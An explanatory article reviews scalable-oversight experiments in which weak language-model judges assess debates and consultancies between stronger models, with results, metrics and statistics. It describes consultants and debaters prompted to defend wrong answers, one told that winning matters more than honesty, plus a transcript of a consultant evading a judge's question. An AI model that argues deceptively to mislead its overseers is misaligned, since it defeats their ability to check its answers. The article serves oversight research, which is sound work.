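# Weak language-model judges on closed knowledge and reasoning questions: debate, consultancy and direct answering compared

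## The three conditions and the questions they are tested on

Debate and consultancy are procedures that help a weaker evaluator, the judge, decide whether a stronger language model's answer is right. In a debate, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In a consultancy, a single stronger model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before accepting or rejecting that answer. Both are compared with direct answering, in which the judge answers alone.

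Researchers are interested in these procedures because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell a true answer from a false one. When they cannot, the model learns to sound truthful. This concern motivated the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for people to give accurate feedback to systems that know more or reason better than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. They conjectured that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so two equally able debaters, each trying to win, would give the judge enough information to choose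 correctly.

To test the bet, an experimenter needs a judge weaker than the debaters and questions with known answers, so that the judge can be scored. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used a smaller or older language model as the judge in place of a person, which costs less and allows many more runs.

### One question under each condition

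Here is an invented question: a block of freshwater ice floats in a tank of sea water. Once the ice has melted, is the water level (1) the same as before or (2) slightly higher? The correct answer is (2). A kilogram of floating ice displaces a kilogram of sea water, which fills only about 976 cubic centimetres because salt makes it denser, while the kilogram of fresh meltwater fills 1,000. Option (1) is tempting because it is correct for ice in a glass of fresh water, the version most textbooks give.

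In direct answering, the judge receives the question and the two options in random order and picks one. A weak model may well recall the glass of water and pick (1).

In a consultancy, the judge also reads an argument for one option from a stronger model, the consultant. The experimenter assigns the option, so the consultant may have to defend an answer it would not give itself; this is called an assigned role. Suppose it gets option (1). It argues that floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. The judge might then ask whether the salt matters. The consultant replies that Archimedes' principle holds for any liquid, which is true but irrelevant. After three such rounds, the judge chooses an option. Kenton and colleagues run each question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with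 it defending the wrong one, so a judge that believed every consultant would score 50%.

In a debate the judge reads both sides. The two debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, without seeing each other's. One argues for (1) much as the consultant did. The other argues for (2), saying that the ice displaces its weight in sea water but melts into fresh water, which is less dense and takes up more room. In the second round each has read the other's opening, so the debater for (2) can point out that the argument for (1) wrongly treats the two kinds of water as equally dense. After the third round the judge reads the transcript and picks an option. Kenton and colleagues did not have the judge ask questions during the debate, because Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that such questions did not help.

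The consultant's prompt makes winning the primary objective, ahead of absolute honesty. Debaters and consultants plan their case in a private section that the judge never sees, and must keep each turn to 150 words.

Kenton and colleagues print a transcript of a consultancy about how many years ago an artificial intelligence first beat a professional at Go. The consultant had to defend 1996. When the judge asked for the names of the program and the player it beat, the consultant named a program, Handtalk, but no player, and retreated from 1996 to "the 1990s". The judge took the evasion as a sign that the claim was unfounded and chose the correct answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was both judge and consultant, so the two were equally capable, and it is unclear how well a weaker judge would have questioned the consultant.

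"Debate" also often refers to a different method, in which several equally able models exchange answers and then vote, without a weaker judge.

### Two kinds of advantage over the judge

Debaters can be ahead of their judge in what they have read or in what they can do. An information gap exists when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. The judge may be just as able as they are: in the example Khan and colleagues give, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo plays every part, and the judge is merely cut off from the text it would need. A capability gap exists when everyone sees the same material but the debaters know more or reason better, as when GPT-4-Turbo debates before the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. (If the same model fills every role and sees the same material, neither gap exists. Khan and colleagues call that case symmetric, and debate is then a way for a model to improve its own answers and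 not a test of oversight.)

When there is an information gap, the judge has to get its facts from the debaters. On a closed question, meaning one with a fixed correct answer and no accompanying source text, the judge can ignore the debaters and work out the answer itself, but it has no document to fall back on when they disagree about a fact. In the ice example, everything the judge needs is already in the words "freshwater" and "sea water". The debater for (2) adds the step from those words to the answer, and the judge has to be able to follow it.

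Kenton and colleagues isolated the contrast by running GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in two forms. In the closed form, the judge and debaters see the question and the options. In the other form, the debaters, but not the judge, also see an expert's written explanation of the correct answer. The questions stay the same, but the debaters' advantage changes from greater ability to access to the explanation. Kenton and colleagues wanted closed tasks because they expect the gap between people and very capable systems to include mathematical and logical reasoning as well as factual knowledge, and a hidden document is an artificial substitute for that gap.

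### Hidden texts, where debate clearly helped

The strongest results for debate come from experiments with an information gap, nearly all of them on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used its science-fiction stories, which are roughly 6,000 or 7,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) long. They kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right with unlimited time. Each question came with the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had marked as most plausible. The judge never saw the story, but debaters could quote from it, and the software marked verbatim quotations as genuine so that the judge could trust at least some sentences.

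In the first of these studies, people played all the roles. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The difference in accuracy is barely significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so participants and timing differ somewhat between the two. Still, the judges' mistakes fit the theory. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get key evidence that the consultant had reason to hide and an opposing debater would have quoted.

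Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was less convincing when it defended the wrong answer, with judges right 87% of the time, against 74% when it defended the right one. GPT-4 debaters also quoted only 127 new characters per round, against 362 for human debaters, and about a third of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

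Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for the debaters. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Both human and model judges did much better with debates than with consultancies or when answering alone.

| Experiment | Debaters and consultants | Judges | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not run | 74% | 84% |
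| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not run | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The bottom row is the most relevant comparison for closed questions. Without the story, a model judge did no better than chance. Debate raised its accuracy to 76%, compared with 92.5% for a model judge that could read the story. Judge accuracy rose as Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, but fell as they made the consultants more persuasive.

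It is unclear how much of debate's benefit on QuALITY comes from the arguments themselves. Kenton and colleagues point to a side experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. If that holds generally, debate helps mostly because two motivated readers search the story for the passages that matter and show them to the judge. This would fit GPT-4's failure in the earlier study, where it brought the judge so little new text. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, because without the quotation check a debater on the wrong side could make up a story in which its answer is true. Closed questions have no text to quote, and Kenton and colleagues removed the quotation system from the prompts for them. On these questions, debate has little or no advantage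 over direct answering.

### The closed question sets

Researchers take closed questions from existing benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, but most of these do not offer a choice between two answers. Kenton and colleagues converted five of them to that format. When a benchmark was already multiple-choice, they kept the correct answer and picked one wrong answer at random. Guessing then scores 50%, so a judge that scores 60% is ten points above chance, whereas with four options it would be 35 points above. Picking the wrong answer at random also makes the choice easier than in the QuALITY experiments, which used the most plausible wrong answer available, because a judge can sometimes rule out an implausible answer without a debate.

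MMLU is the broadest of the five. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Many of the questions come from practice material for exams. Kenton and colleagues leave out one subject, business ethics, because its questions lack clearly right and wrong answers.

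GPQA consists of biology, chemistry and physics questions that specialists wrote to be very hard to answer, even with a web search. Its multiple-choice options are reduced to two in the same way.

TruthfulQA consists of questions hand-picked to get a model to repeat common falsehoods. A judge that follows its first instinct on them can do worse than one that guesses at random. Some of the questions are also ambiguous, so a debater arguing for the wrong answer can reinterpret them.

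GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, such as working out how many cans of soda are left after a party, and Cobbe and colleagues think a bright middle-school pupil could solve them all. The problems have no answer options, so Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short Python programs for each one, ran them, and kept one that produced the right number and one that did not. The judge has to say which program is correct, so the task is partly reading code.

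PrOntoQA is a set of computer-generated logic puzzles that Saparov and He (2022) introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. Each puzzle lists premises (each cat is a carnivore, every carnivore is not herbivorous, Fae is a cat, and several more that the proof doesn't need) and asks whether a conclusion is true, here that Fae is not herbivorous. The judge reads the premises too, so there is no information gap. The two answer options are complete chains of reasoning. One is the correct proof from the data set, and the other is a copy in which Kenton and colleagues swapped "is" and "is not". Saparov and He had found that GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT usually got single deductions right but went wrong when they had to choose which deduction to make next. A judge given two finished proofs doesn't have to make that choice and, in principle, only has to check the steps against the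 premises.

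## How to read an accuracy gap between the conditions

### What perfect debaters could achieve

The case for debate rests partly on computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with a program that must finish quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing time.

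Such a judge can settle problems in the class P alone, since these can be solved quickly. If a single advocate gives it a solution to check, it can settle problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as with a sudoku. In a debate, suppose Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge applies its procedure H to the question q and both statements. Alice wins if she has some x for which H comes out in her favour whatever Bob replies, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Further exchanges add more of these alternating quantifiers. When the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, optimal debate settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, even if this takes exponentially long.

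Debate can help a weak judge check a count of the primes below an enormous number. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this until they are arguing about a single number, which takes about as many rounds as the original number has binary digits, so about 100 rounds for a range of up to 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. The judge only has to add and subtract counts and check whether that last number is prime. Alice cannot win with a false total as long as Bob always picks a half with a wrong count.

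### Why prompted models need not meet the assumptions

Bob has to know which half to pick. The theorem assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues write that no practical system can achieve optimal play, and they call the complexity results "analogies only". In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) note that the honest debater in the original version may have to simulate exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many.

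These results are still about debaters that follow the best strategy. A model would have to learn that strategy in training, and Kenton and colleagues note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's verdicts has converged. In an inference-only experiment, researchers prompt the debaters to play their roles without training them to follow the best strategy. Khan and colleagues read the debates that their human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer.

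The debaters also have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Even two copies of one model may be unequal, because developers train these models to be honest, among other things, and Kenton and colleagues think this may handicap the copy that has to lie. In the original proposal, neither debater has to lie, because both choose their answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments instead make one debater defend a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues did this in their own experiment, reasoning that if the honest side beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy and training should lead to it. Beating a prompted model shows only that the honest side can beat one liar, perhaps a poor one.

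The theorem also assumes that the judge applies H without error. A language model may get even the last and simplest step wrong, or keep a false belief from before the debate. Irving and colleagues infer that above some level of judging ability only the debaters' ability matters, but they leave open whether people reach that level.

Debaters came closest to optimal play in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Two debaters who saw the whole image claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels, and a search program with full access to the judge chose their moves. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the classifier chose among ten digits with random pixels but only between the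 two named digits in the debates. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, and won whenever the classifier's choice among all ten was wrong, the honest side won 74.4% of the time. So about half of the apparent gain depends on making the liar name a digit in advance, which also narrows the classifier's choice to two. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the judge the same two options in every condition.

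Theory also does not clearly favour debate over consultancy. If an advocate can only submit a single argument, a fast judge can check only claims in NP, but a consultant also answers questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites a standard result that a fast judge can check any computation in PSPACE by questioning a single advocate with unlimited computing power. This requires the judge to ask the right questions, and a weak model that improvises has no procedure for choosing them.

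### Consultancy with assigned answers

When the experimenter assigns the answers, accuracy in consultancy is the mean of the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer and its accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one. If the judge believes a right consultant with frequency t and a wrong one with frequency f, the mean is ½t + ½(1 − f), which equals ½ + ½(t − f). A judge that always believes the consultant and a judge that never does therefore both score 50%.

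A hypothetical judge is right 70% of the time alone and 72% of the time with debate. In consultancy, it accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when that answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Its accuracy in consultancy is therefore the mean of 90% and 40%, or 65%.

Debate beats consultancy here by seven points, but only two of those are a gain over direct answering. The other five arise because the judge scores lower with a consultant than it does alone. A study that left out direct answering would report only the seven-point gap. This is why Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that beating consultancy shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time.

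The two-point gap that matters is also hard to detect. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each benchmark, so a score of 70% on one benchmark has a standard error of about four points. Pooling benchmarks and comparing the conditions on the same questions both make a small gap easier to detect, but a two-point difference on a single benchmark is very weak evidence that the conditions differ.

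How often the judge agrees with the consultant can almost entirely determine the result for consultancy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before they retrained it as a judge, compared with 75% for the invented judge. They also report that the GPT-4-Turbo judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half the consultants are wrong, a judge that agrees 90% of the time can score at most 60%, because even if it agrees with every right consultant, it must also agree with 80% of the wrong ones. That alone leaves consultancy at least 16 points short of the 76% that model judges reached with debate in Khan and colleagues' study.

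### When the consultant chooses its own answer

In an open role, the stronger model defends the answer it would itself give. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picks the right answer to closed questions 84% of the time. If the invented judge is still right 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 40% of the time when the consultant is wrong, its accuracy is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.4, or 82%. That is 17 points higher than with assigned answers, even though the judge is the same, because the consultant is wrong less often.

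A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would score 84%. The invented judge gains 6.4 points by rejecting some of the wrong answers but loses 8.4 by rejecting some of the right ones, so it scores two points lower. To score above 84% with this consultant, a judge has to be more than 5.25 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one (84 divided by 16), and this one is only four times as likely. A more accurate consultant is harder for a judge to improve on, and with one that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19.

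Even this example probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because it assumes the same 40% success rate against wrong answers as before. The questions a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than average, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen the answer itself.

Sudhir and colleagues describe an imaginary procedure, OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever answer the stronger model chooses to defend. On a sample of GSM8K problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be highly accurate on these problems, although it involves no oversight. High accuracy with open roles may show only that current models mostly try to give right answers, and it might not carry over to a model that does not.

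*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared people's accuracy with the score they would have got by always copying a language model's answers. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question the model, which they knew to be right most of the time. Its own direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions, so copying them would have scored 75%. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below 75%. The half who had first read a model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, and the other half reached 69%. The two groups' improvements did not differ significantly overall, but in an exploratory analysis the paired arguments helped on the questions that the model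 had got wrong.

### Performance gap recovered

A gain of ten points is more impressive when only twelve were available. Performance gap recovered takes this into account by expressing a gain as a share of the distance between an unaided baseline and a stated ceiling:

(accuracy with the method − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

When there is an information gap, it is easy to measure both a baseline, the judge's accuracy without the text, and a ceiling, the same judge's accuracy with it. For the model judges of Khan and colleagues, these were 48% and 92.5%. Debate reached 75.6%, recovering about 62% of the difference, and consultancy reached 54%, recovering about 13%.

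The share of the gap that debate recovers depends heavily on the ceiling. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% without help and 88% with debate. The study had no measured ceiling for these judges, so it used a figure of 89% from earlier readers of the same kind of question. With that ceiling, debate recovered 97% of the gap. But Khan and colleagues regard 89% as a lower bound, because they had filtered their questions more strictly. If the true ceiling is 100%, debate recovered 70%.

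On a closed question, the judge already has all the available information when it answers directly, so its direct-answering accuracy is both the baseline and the ceiling. An experimenter therefore has to choose another ceiling. If the ceiling is perfect accuracy, debate recovers 7% of the gap for the invented judge, whose accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. If the ceiling is the stronger model's own accuracy of 84%, debate recovers 14% of the gap. Assigned consultancy lowers the judge's accuracy to 65%, so it recovers −36% of that same gap.

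Under the second ceiling, the stronger model's own accuracy, a judge that copies the stronger model recovers 100% of the gap without checking anything. If the two models are close in ability, the gap is so small that noise dominates the result. For example, with a judge at 80% and a stronger model at 84%, a gain of two points counts as recovering half the gap.

### Agent score difference

Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better a stronger model does with the judge by defending the truth. They run each question twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let p(true) be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p(false) the probability that it gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

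log p(true) − log p(false)

The two probabilities come from different runs, so they need not add up to 1. A gullible judge can give 0.9 to the true answer after reading a case for it and 0.6 to the false answer after reading a case for that. When the judge answers alone, it reads no arguments, so the two do add up to 1. They also add up to 1 in a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the model under test.

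Treating the invented judge's percentages as its probabilities on one question, with natural logarithms, gives these values:

| Condition | p(true) | p(false) | Agent score difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Consultancy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Debate | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Judge always defers to a consultant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

This measure and accuracy with open roles differ most in the bottom row. The deferring judge scored 84% there, but its agent score difference is zero, so it gives a model no reason to prefer the truth.

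Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong solution to go with each correct one. The stronger models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Besides debate, consultancy and direct answering, they included a condition in which the judge reads a single argument for one answer and cannot ask questions. They intended this as a simplified version of RLHF.

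Their reported figures use squared errors (Brier scores) instead of logarithms, which become infinite when a probability is zero. This version reduces to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which has a maximum of 2, so the figures can't be compared with the logarithmic ones above. The invented judge would score 0.8 alone and 0.6 in consultancy. Dividing the score by four and adding one half gives the average probability that the judge puts on the correct answer when the model defends each side equally often.

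| Condition in Sudhir and colleagues | Agent score difference (Brier) | Average probability on the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 1.235 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 84% to 86% |

Debate beats consultancy by at least 25 points and the judge alone by three to five. With 100 problems, the smaller gap amounts to only three to five problems, and Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. The conversion also shows that the Brier version ranks the conditions in the same order as assigned-role accuracy would if it averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts. In this experiment, the measure mainly adds the comparison with the judge alone.

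Consultancy does far worse than a single argument without questions, even though questions are supposed to help the judge. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the exchange makes the judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the prompts also differed. The consultant was told that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. The model that wrote the single argument got the debaters' prompt, so it was told to expect an opponent.

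Running debate for four turns instead of two made no significant difference. Sudhir and colleagues point out that, in theory, longer debates help only on harder classes of problems, and that school arithmetic may be too simple to show a benefit. They also warn that their measure assumes a prompted model lies about as well as a genuinely deceptive one.

### Two consultants who never meet

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer and can compare the two side by side, and each debater can rebut the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences with two additional baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenter averages the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together before giving one verdict, but neither consultant has seen what the other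 wrote. Double consultancy therefore controls for hearing both sides, so any further gain in accuracy from debate should come from rebuttal.

Averaging already corrects for a judge that is too easily persuaded. In the example, the invented judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.4 in the other, so the average, 0.65, favours the truth. The average is right whenever p(true) is larger than p(false), that is, when the agent score difference is positive.

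Arnesen and colleagues ran all four conditions on QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained to judge. Accuracy was 68% with ordinary consultancy, 72% with ensembled consultancy, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Seven of the nine points between ordinary consultancy and debate therefore appear in double consultancy, where neither side can rebut the other. The other two may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters had trained on debate and the consultants on ordinary consultancy, so they had learned to argue differently. The judge was also just as accurate on one-round debates, in which neither side could reply, as on two-round debates.

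## Experiments with assigned answers

Before Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY, they tried debate on closed questions and found little benefit. They describe three such trials in an appendix, as part of their argument for hiding a text from the judge.

### GPT-4 as its own judge

The broadest trial covered ten benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued for two candidate answers to each question and then judged the arguments. Khan and colleagues compared debate with the best score that a single GPT-4 reached under any of four prompts: the bare question, the question preceded by five solved examples, an instruction to reason step by step, and an instruction to make a plan and then carry it out. Debate did worse on every benchmark except TruthfulQA.

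If debate and answering alone were equally good, a split of nine to one or worse in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time. But the comparison is biased against debate, because answering alone is represented by the best of four prompts, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If the four prompts are equally good and their errors independent, the best score is on average about one standard error above the true accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time on a sample of 400 questions, that is two percentage points. This bias could therefore explain some of debate's nine losses, but it would not have hidden a large gain from debate.

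The experiments were also biased in debate's favour, because debaters assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded, which made the judge's choice easy. Debate still lost on nine benchmarks.

TruthfulQA may differ because its questions invite a common mistake. A model that answers alone can repeat the mistake without considering the alternative, but in a debate one side has to argue for that alternative. On an ordinary arithmetic problem, GPT-4 doesn't overlook an alternative in this way, so an opponent has nothing similar to point out. This explanation is a guess, and one exception among ten benchmarks could also be due to chance.

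The trial has limited bearing on oversight because GPT-4 played every role, so it did not test whether a weak judge can use arguments that it could not have produced.

### A weaker judge and harder questions

Khan and colleagues created a capability gap by having Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, judge debates between copies of GPT-4. On MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than when it answered the questions directly. They mention this result in a few sentences and give no figures.

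They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit from them. Alternatively, it may have ignored the debates, as a judge can on any closed question. Either would leave average accuracy unchanged. A judge that ignores the debate gives the same answers as before, while one that weighs arguments badly changes many answers, about as many for the better as for the worse. Average accuracy doesn't show which problem a judge has, and so whether it needs a reason to read the debate or needs to get better at judging.

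In the third trial, Khan and colleagues looked at whether debate would do better on questions the judge usually got wrong. GPT-4 already scored above 70% on each of the ten benchmarks from the question alone, so they used GPQA, on which it scored below 40% even with solved examples and step-by-step reasoning. The trial was informal, and their impression was that the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive case for the right answer.

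A rough calculation makes that impression plausible. GPQA's questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, and a score of 40% means that k is 20%. On four questions out of five, then, the GPT-4 debater assigned the right answer would have had no better idea than its opponent of why it was right. (Real models have partial knowledge, so the division is not this clean.)

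The questions have to be hard enough that the judge needs the debaters' help, but easy enough that the debaters can provide it. Khan and colleagues recommended trying weaker judges again, especially on GPQA, once the next generation of models was released.

### Five benchmarks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger experiment later in 2024. They used 640 questions, 128 from each of the five closed benchmarks (MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and PrOntoQA). The study also included four tasks with hidden texts or images, and it made about five million calls to language models in total.

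Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. Of the four judges, the weakest was Gemma 7B, a small open-weight Google model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro were in the middle and judged about equally well. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best judge, but there was no capability gap between it and the debaters or consultant because they were the same model. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and even the strongest is now several generations old.

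For each turn in the three-round debates, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four drafts and used the one it rated most persuasive. Kenton and colleagues mention this selection only for debate, so the consultant probably used its first draft. That would give debate a slight advantage over consultancy, but it probably doesn't matter, because debates without the selection were about as useful to the judges.

With six turns of at most 150 words, a judge read up to 900 words of argument and then had to name an answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. A judge answering alone had to do the same from just the question and the two options. This baseline is easier to beat than the one Khan and colleagues used, which took the best-performing of several prompts, including two that let the lone model reason. In Kenton and colleagues' study, only the judge that reads a debate sees the problem worked through,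 perhaps twice, so part of any gain might come from seeing some reasoning rather than from reading two sides. When they let the judges reason before answering, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell.

Language-model judges often prefer an answer because of its position, whether first or second. To offset this, Kenton and colleagues put most questions to the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders and a new debate each time, and averaged the two results.

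### Results by judge

Debate beat consultancy on the closed questions, as it had on QuALITY, though consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline. Whether debate also beat direct answering depended on the judge.

| Judge | Ability compared with the debaters | Accuracy with debate compared with direct answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Higher (p = 0.037) |
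| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same model | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues plot the accuracies for each judge and benchmark. In the text, they give the direction of the differences and these two p-values.

Two of the judges, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored lower with debate than when answering alone, and lower still with consultancy, where the consultant might argue for either side.

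Kenton and colleagues set aside the top and bottom rows. They argue that Gemini 1.5 Pro judging its own debates reveals little about oversight, and that Gemma 7B is probably too weak to benefit much from a debate. From the results for the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, they conclude that debate has little or no benefit.

The argument for leaving out Gemini 1.5 Pro is sound, and one could have made it before seeing any data. The loss does agree with what Khan and colleagues found for GPT-4, so results from two model families now show that arguing with itself tends to make a model's answers worse, at least when it has only instructions to guide it.

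Leaving out Gemma 7B is harder to justify. A judge that knew it had learned nothing from a debate would give the same answer as it would have without one, so its score would not change. Gemma 7B scored lower, so the debates must have either led it to abandon some right answers or confused it with 900 words of argument. If debate can make a judge less accurate when it is much weaker than the debaters, then debate is unsafe at the kind of gap in ability for which Irving and colleagues proposed it. But the lower score may instead come from Gemma 7B's poor reading of long texts in general, which a person would not share. The experiment can't show whether the gap in ability or the poor reading is responsible.

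If Gemma 7B is included, one of the three judges weaker than the debaters gained, one lost, and the third's result was too close to call. Kenton and colleagues interpret the results as showing that debate helps judges in a middle range, who are good enough to follow the arguments but not so good that they don't need them. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they proposed it after seeing the four data points it fits.

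Kenton and colleagues also included 128 college-level questions with images from the MMMU benchmark. As with closed questions, the judge sees everything the debaters see. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it again judged its own arguments. The difference between debate and direct answering was not significant (p = 0.11). The paper is inconsistent about consultancy. According to the main text, consultancy did significantly worse than the other conditions on these questions, but according to an appendix, debate and consultancy differed clearly except here.

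### The same judges with hidden texts

The other half of the study makes it less likely that the weak results came from the set-up, for example from poor prompts or debaters who argue badly. Kenton and colleagues ran the same four judges and the same debaters on three tasks with an information gap: QuALITY, the version of GPQA in which the debaters see an expert's explanation, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. On these tasks, debate beat both consultancy and direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than when answering alone.

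Each task has 128 questions, so this comparison uses 384 questions and the one for closed questions uses 640. Debate's benefit was easier to detect here despite the smaller sample, which means it was considerably larger than on closed questions. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro can evidently benefit from a debate when the debaters have facts to pass on.

Even there, every judge did best when it could read the text itself, and on a closed question no text is hidden from the judge.

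### How small a difference the study could detect

Suppose a judge answers 75% of questions correctly. The standard error of that figure over n questions is √(0.75 × 0.25 / n), which is 3.8 points for the 128 questions of one benchmark and 1.7 points for all 640 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 7.5 points for one benchmark and 3.4 points for the five together.

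The difference between two conditions includes the sampling error of both. If Kenton and colleagues had used one set of 640 questions for debate and another for direct answering, the uncertainty in the difference would have been ±4.7 points overall and ±10.6 points on a single benchmark.

Both conditions used the same questions, which reduces the uncertainty. Only questions that the judge gets right in one condition and wrong in the other count for or against debate. Suppose this happens on a fifth of the 640 questions, or 128. If debate made no difference, about half of these would be corrections and half would be new mistakes. A result significant at the usual 5% level would need at least 76 corrections to 52 new mistakes, a net gain of 24 questions, or 3.75 percentage points. On a single benchmark, a fifth of the questions is about 26, and the split would have to be at least 19 to 7, a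 net gain of more than nine points.

Kenton and colleagues used a paired permutation test, which is built on the same idea. Each question has one score with debate and one without. If the condition made no difference, these labels would be interchangeable, so the test randomly swaps or keeps them for each question, then recalculates the difference in accuracy. It repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, which for GPT-3.5 was roughly 370 of the 10,000.

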